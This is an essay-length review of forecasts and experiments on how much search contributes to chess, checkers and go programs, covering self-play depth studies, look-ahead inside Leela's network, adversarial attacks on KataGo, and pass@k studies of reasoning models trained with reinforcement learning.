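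Halfway through the bet, Hans Berliner, the world correspondence chess champion from 1965 to 1968, made the most detailed technical case against search. In *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), he noted that programs had hardly improved since 1968. The best were still in class C, just below the middle of the range for human tournament players. He took this as a sign that the standard design was near its limit.

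Berliner accepted search as a way to verify a move but objected to using it to discover one. Without a goal to guide its search, a program has to try ten or more moves at every turn, and the tree becomes too wide to search deeply. The programs of 1974 looked about five plies ahead, and every two additional plies multiplied the search time by about 20. Berliner estimated that a master needs to look 14 plies ahead at least once a game. One of his examples begins with a queen sacrifice and ends in mate 19 plies later. He thought nearly every master would find it, but that no program then in use could.

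His alternative was "more evaluation and less search". A program should describe the position in terms of attacks, defences and the duties of each piece, and use the description to pick a few moves worth checking. Spending much more time on each position would limit it to about 5,000 positions, so to reach 14 plies it would have to consider fewer than two moves at each point on average. His own program, CAPS-II, regularly searched 10 plies deep, but it played complete games badly and missed some combinations that a shallow search of every move would have found.

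Berliner also admitted that in one test position he spent more than a minute looking for the winning idea, and at first missed the key queen check because his attention was on the other side of the board. His program found the check immediately. People and programs that consider only a few selected moves overlook things. A program that tries every move avoids this problem within the depth it can reach.

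Berliner concluded that nobody could extend the existing programs to master level. He wrote that a program would "never play Master chess" unless it followed up every unstable feature of a position until it settled. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* describes the Northwestern programs from version 4.0 on as type A, meaning that they searched every move. Regan's *Chess and Informatics* (2017) dates the first master rating for a program to 1981, seven years after Berliner's forecast, and says that by 1980 people considered brute force the dominant approach. The programs that reached master level followed up captures and some checks, but far from all the features Berliner had in mind.

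His figures were sound, and they show how his conclusion went wrong. If two more plies take 20 times as long, then a machine that runs $s$ times faster gains

$$\frac{2\log s}{\log 20}$$

plies. The Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives the speed of Chess 4.7 as 3,000 positions a second. Deep Blue examined 200 million, which is about 67,000 times as many, and the formula turns this into a little over seven plies. That is a poor return on such a large increase in speed, and in this sense the combinatorial explosion never went away. But seven plies make an enormous difference in chess.

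Berliner also estimated that the best programs of his time effectively considered five or six moves at each point. A tree of that width, 14 plies deep, has between 6 billion and 78 billion final positions, far too many for the computers of 1974. Deep Blue could have scored them all in between half a minute and six and a half minutes. Deep Blue did not search in quite this way, but the calculation shows that faster hardware could also reach the 14 plies that Berliner thought only better knowledge could provide.

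He expected programs with richer concepts to overtake the best human players eventually, and suggested that the last step might be to let a program acquire knowledge from experience. AlphaGo fits that description better than Deep Blue does. He also changed his methods, leading the team that built HiTech, which combined fast search with hardware for recognising patterns. In 1988 HiTech beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker in a match.

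### Tinsley, Kasparov and the limits of brute force

Experts on a panel at a 1984 computing conference still could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human chess player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. A computer did so in 1997.

Checkers came first and gave the sceptics some support. In August 1992 the world champion, Marion Tinsley, defended his title against Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta. Chinook searched deeply and had databases of solved endgames. Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew the rest. In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) concluded that current brute-force methods alone would not beat human champions at games as complex as checkers. They argued that beyond a certain depth more search is not worth the extra computation, that checkers programs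 were close to that point, and that programmers would have to deal with this problem before computers could dominate checkers or chess.

This forecast is hard to judge because of the word "alone". Chinook became champion in 1994 after Tinsley fell ill and withdrew from a rematch following six draws, so nobody knows who would have won. In 2007 Schaeffer's group solved checkers, proving that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

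Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and the proof did not require trying them all. The group worked backwards from the end of the game to build a database of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion of them, and searched forwards from the start only as far as they needed to connect with it. The 1993 forecast failed if this method was brute force, but it held if the databases and the careful choice of lines count as something more. The result supports either verdict because the forecast did not define in advance what would count as more than brute force.

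Kasparov beat Deep Blue at chess in 1996 but lost the return match in May 1997 by 3.5 to 2.5. Deep Blue had hundreds of special chess chips and a detailed evaluation function, which its builders tuned with help from grandmasters. It did not win by speed alone, but speed was the main difference between it and the programs that Levy had beaten. Regan quotes Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, as saying in 1990 that their machine "reaches the same ends by different means" from human players. They also forecast that searching a billion positions a second would produce a rating of 3400, several hundred points above any human. Deep Blue ran at a fifth of that speed, so the match did not test the predicted rating, but they were right that greater speed would produce stronger play.

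Critics of chess programs had therefore identified a real limit. No program could search deeply enough to play like a master until about 1981, or like a world champion until 1997. Faster machines, better move ordering and better evaluation removed that limit without changing the basic design, which Berliner and McCarthy had expected to stop improving.

### Go

In go, the critics of plain search were right for much longer. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess. With ideal alpha-beta pruning, a chess program that looks 14 plies ahead has to score about 129 billion positions, which would take 11 minutes at Deep Blue's speed. Searching to the same depth in go would take about 19 years at that speed.

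Besides the width of the search, go was difficult because its positions were hard to evaluate. A chess program can roughly judge who is winning by counting pieces. In go the stones are all alike, and whether a group survives may depend on a fight on the far side of the board. Nobody found a good way to capture this in an evaluation function. The speed that had beaten Kasparov was therefore of little use, because even a deep search would have ended in positions that the program could not score.

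Shortly after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at go. This was a reasonable guess for someone who expected programmers to keep using the methods that had worked in chess.

From 2006 go programs improved quickly by using Monte Carlo tree search, which then scored a position by playing the game out to the end many times with largely random moves. Programmers lacked a good evaluation function for go, but this method didn't need one, because the score of a finished game can be counted. By 2013 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone could beat a professional, but only if it began with four extra stones on the board. Coulom, who knew as much about the subject as anyone, told Wired in 2014 that a program might need another ten years to win without such help. A program did so about eight years earlier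 than that.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks. Its policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. A second network learned from those games to estimate who was winning. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

After this match, the sceptics were still right that alpha-beta search with a handwritten evaluation function had failed at go, even on faster computers. Their mistake was to conclude that a digital computer could not play go well, or that success would take a century. They assumed that a person had to write down the missing judgement, or that it had to come from a new kind of machine. Dreyfus had seen that go needs a sense of the whole board, but did not expect a digital computer to acquire one by training.

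McCarthy's condition is harder to assess. Nobody gave AlphaGo a separate procedure for dividing the board into parts and combining the results. Its networks may have learned to do something similar, in which case he was right about what go requires, but no programmer had to work out how to do it first.

### What the score is worth

The table lists a verdict for each forecast. If the forecaster set no date, the verdict is based on the first event that could have proved the forecast wrong.

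| Who and when | Forecast | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion within ten years | Championship-level play by 1967 | Wrong; it took until 1997 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer finds and proves an important new theorem within ten years | Such a theorem by 1967 | Wrong |
| Simon, 1957 | Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value within ten years | None agreed | Cannot be scored |
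| Simon, 1957 | Most theories in psychology are programs, or statements about them, within ten years | The state of psychology in 1967 | Wrong, though computer models had real influence |
| Gelernter, 1960 | Machines prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years | Such theorems by 1963 | Wrong |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Checkers is within reach of digital computers | Chinook, 1992–2007 | Right |
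| Dreyfus, 1965 | Significant progress in chess and go needs a different sort of computer | Deep Blue, 1997; AlphaGo, 2016 | Wrong |
| Levy, 1968 | No program beats him in a match within ten years | Match with Chess 4.7, 1978 | Right |
| Lighthill, 1973 | No highly general learning system with a large store of knowledge before 2000 | The state of AI in 2000 | Right |
| Berliner, 1974 | Existing chess programs cannot be extended to master level | First master rating, 1981 | Wrong |
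| McCarthy, 1974 | Master chess probably needs flexible general patterns | First master rating, 1981 | Probably wrong |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 1993 | Current brute force alone will not beat champions at games like checkers | Chinook, 1994 and 2007; Deep Blue, 1997 | Depends on the meaning of "alone" |
| Hut, 1997 | Go may take a hundred years or more | AlphaGo, 2016 | Wrong; it took 19 years |
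| Coulom, 2014 | Go may take another ten years | AlphaGo, 2016 | Wrong; it took two years |

Four of the five optimistic forecasts by Simon and Gelernter failed, and the fifth, about music, cannot be scored. Among those who predicted that machines would fail or be slow, Levy and Lighthill were right, and both limited their forecasts to a fixed period of less than thirty years. Those who said that a method or type of machine could not do the job at all were mostly wrong.

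The table is weak evidence that sceptics are reliable about the next decade or two and unreliable after that, because it lists forecasts that became famous. People still repeat Simon's predictions because they failed so badly, and Dreyfus's because a machine later did what he had said it could not. Hundreds of researchers must have made duller forecasts in those years, in grant applications and at conferences, and most of those forecasts are forgotten. If dull forecasts are more often right, the table makes forecasters in general look less accurate than they were.

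The choice of games adds a bias against the sceptics. Chess, checkers and go are famous in the history of AI largely because machines ended up winning at them. When a critic correctly predicted that a method would fail, the researchers usually moved on to something else, and the failure got little publicity. The general theorem provers of the 1960s, for example, failed because of the combinatorial explosion, much as Lighthill described. A fair list would include many more projects like these.

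A forecast with no end date, such as "No computer of this type will ever do it", is also at a disadvantage, because it can be proved wrong but never proved right. If Levy had said "never" in 1968, his forecast would still have held in 1978, but the table would have listed it as a failure after 1989.

The 14 rows are also not independent tests, so percentages calculated from the table would mean very little. Simon's four predictions came from one talk and one theory. The same chess programs refuted both Berliner and McCarthy, and AlphaGo's win settled three rows.

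The selection matters much less for the individual verdicts. Deep Blue and AlphaGo refute the claim that digital computers cannot play chess or go at the highest level, however many correct forecasts are missing from the list. But nobody can use this record to estimate a rate, such as how often a critic who says "it is only search" about a new system will be right about what it cannot do. That would require collecting forecasts before the results were known, including those about tasks that machines never managed.

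## Experiments on game programs: what search adds and what the program knows

Experiments can measure how much of a chess or go program's strength comes from search. The history of these programs does not show this. Deep Blue, for example, was faster than earlier programs but also had a better evaluation function, so its win does not show how much each contributed. In the simplest experiment, a program plays a copy of itself that looks one ply less far ahead. Both copies have the same chess knowledge, so any lasting difference in their results comes from the extra ply.

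### What one more ply is worth

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs ran the first such experiment in 1982 with Belle, then the world champion among chess computers. He tested versions that searched 3 to 8 plies deep, and each extra ply added 246 rating points on average.

Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A player whose rating is $d$ points higher should score

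$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of the available points, with a draw counting as half. An advantage of 200 points gives 0.76, or 76 points from 100 games. Thompson's 246 points give about 80, and 400 points give 91.

The gains did not shrink as programs searched deeper. Almost everyone had expected them to, because a program that has already found most of what matters has less left to find. If every ply were worth 200 points at any depth, faster computers alone could take a chess program past any human player, without anyone adding more chess knowledge.

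Other researchers repeated the experiment with their own programs. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, collected their results:

| Year | Program | Depths (plies) | Rating gain per ply | Games in total | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 3–8 | 246 | 100 | 20 |
| 1983 | Belle | 4–9 | 217 | 300 | 20 |
| 1990 | HiTech | 4–9 | 195 | 1,056, shared with Lotech | 16 |
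| 1990 | Lotech | 4–9 | 232 | 1,056, shared with HiTech | 16 |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 3–9 | 228 | 120 | 20 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 3–9 | 200 | 480 | 80 |

Heinz concluded that none of these experiments had enough games to measure the gains, although the gains look remarkably consistent. If the deeper version scores 15 points in a 20-game match, the result corresponds to a rating gap of 191 points. The standard error of a score $w$ over $n$ games is $\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$, or about 0.097 here. The true score could easily be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 40 to 480 points. Heinz estimated that each match would need at least 1,000 games.

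He then played that many, using Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. Of his 17,150 games, 2,500 were a check on the setup, in which two identical copies played each other and White scored 51.4 percent. The rest made up seven matches:

| Depths (plies) | Games | Score of the deeper version | Rating gap | Drawn games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 71.5% | 159 | 30.5% |
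| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 72.5% | 169 | 35.5% |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 68.8% | 137 | 40.4% |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 66.4% | 118 | 45.3% |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 65.6% | 112 | 48.5% |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 64.1% | 101 | 51.3% |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 61.9% | 84 | 52.4% |

Deeper search brings diminishing returns. Heinz found with 95 percent confidence that the steps up to 9, 10, 11 and 12 plies were worth less than the steps up to 6, 7 and 8, though he could not determine the exact shape of the decline. The deeper-searching version lost about as often at every depth, but as depth increased it won fewer games and drew more.

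The table is also good evidence of how much search can do by itself. The seven gaps add up to 880 points, all gained with the same evaluation function. That total may be inflated, because nobody knew how well rating gaps between copies of one program carry over to other opponents, and Heinz tested only Fritz. But there was no sign of a depth beyond which further search stopped mattering. When Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies, it still changed its choice of best move in 15 to 17 percent of them at each new ply beyond the eighth, though not every change was necessarily an improvement.

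### Trading search for knowledge

If knowledge can stand in for search, a program that knows less should gain more from each extra ply. Berliner's team could test this well because Lotech was HiTech with part of its chess knowledge removed. Lotech gained 232 points per ply and HiTech gained 195. The difference is in the expected direction, but with 16 games per match it could easily be chance.

In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) observed that a program with perfect knowledge of a game would not need to search, and that one able to search the whole game would need no other knowledge. Their experiments with chess, checkers and Othello supported a trade-off between search and knowledge, and they argued that the steady gains reported from deeper search in chess were misleading. In related work, they and their colleagues suggested that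 chess programs' many mistakes and long games against themselves hid the diminishing returns. Heinz thought their statistics were too weak to establish this, but his own matches showed the decline they had expected.

So a critic who calls a chess program "only search" describes one end of a scale. Programmers can move along it by making the evaluation slower and better, or simpler and faster, and still get programs of similar strength. It would be odd if the program at one end understood chess and an equally strong one slightly further along did not.

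### Taking the search away

Neural networks made the opposite experiment possible. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself, has one network whose policy and value outputs do the work of AlphaGo's two networks. Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open-source program with the same design. Both normally use Monte Carlo tree search, but either output can also choose a move without it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared the results:

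| Program | Policy output alone | Value output alone | With 400 rounds of tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy output and 566 to Leela's. By the Elo formula, Leela with search should score about 96 points in 100 games against its own policy. A search of 400 rounds is tiny compared with Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, but it helps so much because the network has already picked out the moves worth examining.

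In go, too, a program's network can play at expert level on its own, and search makes the program much stronger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that the network of KataGo, the strongest publicly available go program, played about as well without search as one of the hundred best players in Europe. With 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one round of tree search, KataGo was much stronger than any human.

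In a paper first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues also trained a new network to play without tree search. They took positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine, evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. The program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

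The largest version reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Nearly every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before, so it had not simply memorised the answers. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles had starting positions in the training data, and Block's imaginary table would have contained no answers for the rest.

"Without search" needs some qualification, however, because a program that lists every legal move, scores each and picks the best is searching one ply deep. The network also had a weakness in positions that it was winning easily. Its training data gave every forced mate a winning chance of 100 percent, whether it took three moves or ten, so the program could switch between ways of winning and never finish the game. The researchers dealt with this by using Stockfish, an engine that searches, to help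 finish some of the games. If the five best moves all scored above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played Stockfish's top move.

The network could not detect threats of a draw by repetition either, because it received only the current position and not the earlier moves. It also made occasional tactical mistakes. These may help explain why its rating against other programs was only 2299, almost 600 points lower than against people. Another possible reason is that people tend to resign lost games, so the network did not have to play them out. People and programs also rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable.

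The most important qualification is that the network learned from a program that searches. Stockfish took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor to produce the training data, and spent nearly all of that time searching. The network learned to predict the results of these searches without running them. Its predictions were imperfect, since Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move was rated 2711 in the tournament where the network was rated 2299. Leela's policy also learns from search, by imitating the moves that its own tree search visits most. A critic can fairly say that search produced the skill in both cases, but that describes how the programs acquired their judgement, and a person can also acquire good judgement by working through many variations.

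### How far networks have come since

Later networks play better with less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 2374 for a Leela network that evaluates the position once and plays the move its policy ranks highest. This involves no search, not even one ply, and takes less than a fiftieth of the computation of Ruoss's largest model. The same network reached 2466 when it scored the position after every legal move. It also made the full Leela engine more than 100 points stronger than an older network did, and versions of Leela with the new design beat Stockfish to win several computer tournaments. Search therefore remained useful with the better network, which made it more effective.

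Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to improve this network by having it play against itself, without tree search in training or play. Their best gain was 16.6 points, with an uncertainty of about 8. They don't call such networks "grandmaster" because the evidence comes from fast online games and matches between programs, and nobody has tested one at the slow pace of serious tournaments.

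Their tests on forced mates show where the network falls short without search. Before the extra training, it solved 99.9 percent of mates in one move, 98.8 percent of mates in two, 92.6 percent in three, 77.2 percent in four and 58.0 percent in five. Longer puzzles are harder partly because the network has to get every move right, but it also gets worse at finding the first move as the mate gets further away. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after one correct move, so dividing 58.0 by 77.2 gives a rough estimate of how often the network finds the first move of a mate in five, about 75 percent. The same calculation gives 99 percent for mates in two.

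Solving puzzles well doesn't necessarily mean playing well, though, because most positions in a game have no forced win to find. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network on puzzles alone, its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but its playing strength fell by 258 points.

The strongest programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. These ratings come from a different list than the 2374 figure, so the difference between them does not measure what search adds.

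### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that processes a position only once seems to be the machine version of what Dreyfus called "zeroing in". It might recognise a good move from the pattern of pieces, as a player might learn that attacking two pieces with a knight is usually a good idea. But it might also calculate some of what will happen next. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the inside of Leela's policy network to find out whether it does.

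The network has 15 layers, each with a set of numbers for every square of the board. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. If the network looks ahead, its numbers should contain information about the player's second move before the player makes the first, and its choice of first move should depend on that information.

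To test this, they made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that changed the network's preferred move. They saved the numbers the network produced for the changed board, then ran the original position again and swapped in the saved numbers for a single square in a single layer. If the swap made the correct move much less likely, the original numbers for that square mattered to the network's choice.

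Swapping the tenth layer's numbers for the square where the player's second move would land typically had an effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. Apart from the square that had been altered and the square of the first move, no other square would typically have cut it below about 37 percent. The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. This connection is one number among about 1.5 million like it, and setting it to zero could cut the probability from 50 to 18 percent or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

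Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate model that takes the network's internal numbers as input. The probe predicted the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy. The swapping experiment shows that the network uses this information, whereas a probe alone shows only that the information is present.

Jenner and colleagues chose these hard puzzles, each with one best line, because look-ahead would help, and they do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) followed longer lines in the same network and found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, the latter seven plies into the future. His probe's accuracy was low at that distance, but higher than for a random network. He also studied 609 puzzles with two promising lines. When he disrupted the squares that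 mattered for one line, the network often switched to the other, which suggests that it had been evaluating both.

Looking ahead correctly does not guarantee a good move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one. These puzzles still showed signs of look-ahead. Most of the discarded solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. In 97 percent of these puzzles, its value output gave the position after the correct move a better chance of winning than the position after the move the network chose.

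The researchers suspected that the network lost solutions because it had learned to prefer safe play. When they adjusted its internal numbers to weaken this preference, it recovered 71.7 percent of them. The preference is probably useful in most games. Much of the overriding of solutions happens in the last layer, which also raises the network's rating from 1670 to 2268.

A newer Leela network makes similar mistakes. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a position in which White can checkmate at once with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. They traced the error to the network giving too much weight to a pawn's role in defence. They also found that the network processes candidate moves largely in parallel.

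All this makes it hard to separate search from intuition. The policy network contains no search code, and it does the same amount of calculation for every position, so it cannot spend longer on a difficult line of play, as a tree search can. But it does use information about later moves, and in some positions it seems to compare two lines, so it would be wrong to call its choices pure pattern recognition. Calling it a search program would go too far, because the evidence that it compares many alternatives is weaker than the evidence that it looks ahead.

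Leela also has a quick, rough stage followed by a slow, careful one, a possibility that Dreyfus's dilemma about unconscious counting left out. Its policy's fast look-ahead works well over a few plies but weakens after that, so a slower search can add a lot. Human players may not work this way, but the combination is possible.

### What lies beyond the horizon

The best-known real limit of search is the horizon effect, in which a program plays delaying moves that only push a loss beyond the depth it searches. Berliner, who named the effect in 1973, also described the reverse mistake, in which a program takes a gain too early because waiting for a better moment would put the gain beyond that depth.

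Following captures and checks past the normal depth, as Shannon proposed, reduces the horizon effect and handles exchanges well. Searching deeper also helps, but the program can still miss what happens beyond the new depth limit.

Fortresses are harder to deal with. In a fortress, the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the stronger side can never break through. The position is a draw, but a program that is far ahead in material can examine millions of continuations and still be far ahead at the end of each. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a fortress from a game between Leela and Stockfish. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish gave itself a score that normally means a certain win. Its score stayed far too high for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. The paper's network, evaluating the position once, gave a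 draw a probability of 76 percent and put 92.8 percent on the only move that held it.

The two researchers helped develop Leela's networks and picked this example to show the networks' strengths, so it cannot show how often such cases occur. But it is a clear case of a limit that more search did not fix. The mistake was in the scores at the end of each line, and a better evaluation of positions could correct it.

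### How to beat a superhuman go program

In go, the failure was the opposite. Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network on any position. The first attack exploited a detail of the computer scoring rules: it got KataGo to pass, ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this attack with a simple rule and trained a second attacker.

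The second attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo's network playing without search, and 97.3 percent when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. More search lowered the attacker's win rate slowly, to 82 percent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 percent of 50 games at ten million. Searching ten million visits takes more than an hour per move even on a fast home computer.

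The attacker plays go so badly that human amateurs beat it. But Kellin Pelrine, a go expert on the team, learned the trick from its games and used it himself to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would practically never lose to anyone.

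The losses came mostly from the network's learned judgement. KataGo lost every game when the network played alone, so the weakness was there before any search began. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often corrected this only one move before losing the ring. Wang and colleagues also compared positions with a ring to nearly identical ones without it, and found that the network's internal numbers suddenly diverged in a few places in one layer.

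Search did not repair the error because it relied on the same network to choose and score moves. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search tends to make few visits to the moves that capture it. A search that tried every move would not depend on the network in this way, but go has too many moves for such a search to look far ahead. The combinatorial explosion therefore still matters, because the program has to rely on the network's evaluations without enough computing time to check them.

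KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 percent of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger defences and beat each of them. The first was KataGo's own continued training on such positions. A new attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91 percent of games at 512 visits, using a different trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones. Another beat the May 2024 network in 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits by using a larger ring. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender nearly always beat the earlier attackers,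 but a new one won 81 percent of games against it at 512 visits, with less than 5 percent as much training computation as the defender. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, which also lost to ring attacks.

Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that learns only from games against itself may never meet an opponent that tests its judgement of rings, so nothing corrects the error. They reached this explanation by elimination and had not tested a program that learned in some other way.

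These experiments give a critic better grounds than "it is only search" for saying that KataGo does not fully understand go. Beginners can learn to defend against the rings after someone explains the danger, and small changes in shape do not confuse them, whereas KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to new variations. The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody can stop a human player from learning and then use more than 2,000 days of processor time to look for a weakness. Even so, KataGo's weakness is real, and it lies outside the program's search.

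## Experiments on reasoning models: new ability or better sampling

Companies make reasoning models by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely and the failures less likely. Critics make a modern form of the "it is only search" objection, saying that reinforcement learning adds no ability and only makes the model quicker to find answers that the base model would have produced in enough attempts.

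This version of the objection is easy to test, unlike many earlier ones. Researchers can sample the base model many times and check whether it ever solves the problems that the trained model solves.

### What pass@k measures

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k samples. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

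A model that gets a problem right 1 percent of the time has about a 92 percent chance of getting it right at least once in 256 samples. Drawing many samples therefore reveals abilities that a single attempt would nearly always miss.

In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ would include a correct one:

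$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent.

A benchmark score is an average over problems, so one model can score higher than another at k = 1 and lower at k = 256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 60 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 95 percent and zero. The average pass@1 rises from 31 to 47.5 percent, but the average pass@256 falls from almost 100 to 50 percent.

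A model can also reach a high pass@k by guessing. Many of these experiments use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Blind guessing among these 1,000 answers succeeds at least once in 256 tries about 23 percent of the time, and in 1,024 tries about 64 percent of the time. A model that narrows the answer to 100 possibilities and then guesses will score about 92 percent at k = 256. Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

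With enough samples, even random text would include a correct proof of any provable statement. So the claim that a base model could already solve a problem is meaningful only if it includes the number of samples the model would need. Without that number, the same argument would show that AlphaZero learned nothing, because a program that picks legal chess moves at random will eventually play every game that AlphaZero plays.

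### The case that training only improves sampling

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for the objection. For mathematics, it compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to versions trained with reinforcement learning. It made similar comparisons on programming and on questions about images, with up to 1,024 samples per problem.

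The trained models were better on the first attempt, but as the number of attempts per problem rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The overlap was slightly less complete in programming, where the trained model solved 20 problems in a stretch of about 50, including one that its base model had missed.

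Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled pass@1 but left pass@256 nearly unchanged, since 0.8 points is only six or seven problems. After that, pass@1 rose slowly and pass@256 clearly fell. Across six training algorithms, pass@256 on these problems was always between 67.0 and 69.7 percent. These results are good evidence that training didn't widen the range of problems the model could solve, but the results up to 150 steps are much weaker evidence that it narrowed that range.

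To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and for 5 of the 6 AIME problems they could judge.

At least one of the solutions described as "sound" contains errors. The paper prints an AIME solution as an example of correct reasoning, but it reaches the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic errors cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The method is right, and the model had already dropped two attempts that led to impossible results, so this was hardly a blind guess. Still, a strict marker would not accept the solution, while it counts as a full success under pass@k.

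Yue and colleagues went further and concluded that all the trained models' lines of reasoning already exist in the base models. Their evidence for this is thinner. They found that the trained model's answers to two AIME problems had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model could predict their tokens fairly well. But perplexity averages over every token, so a crucial step that the base model would take only once in a thousand tries raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by about 0.7 percent, too little to notice.

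Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the objection on 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. These problems were not hard for the base model, which got them right 23.5 percent of the time on average. The "before" score came from taking the model's most likely token at every step, which happened to produce wrong answers on these problems.

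Some of the gain from training came from formatting answers correctly rather than from better mathematics. In one experiment by Du and colleagues, the checker accepted an answer only if the model had put it inside a required marker. Short training raised the score from 5.0 to 17.5 percent. When they ignored the marker and checked only whether the number was right, the score went from 27.5 to 30.8 percent, well within the margin of error. After 2,000 more steps, the score without the marker requirement rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, so longer training added some real accuracy.

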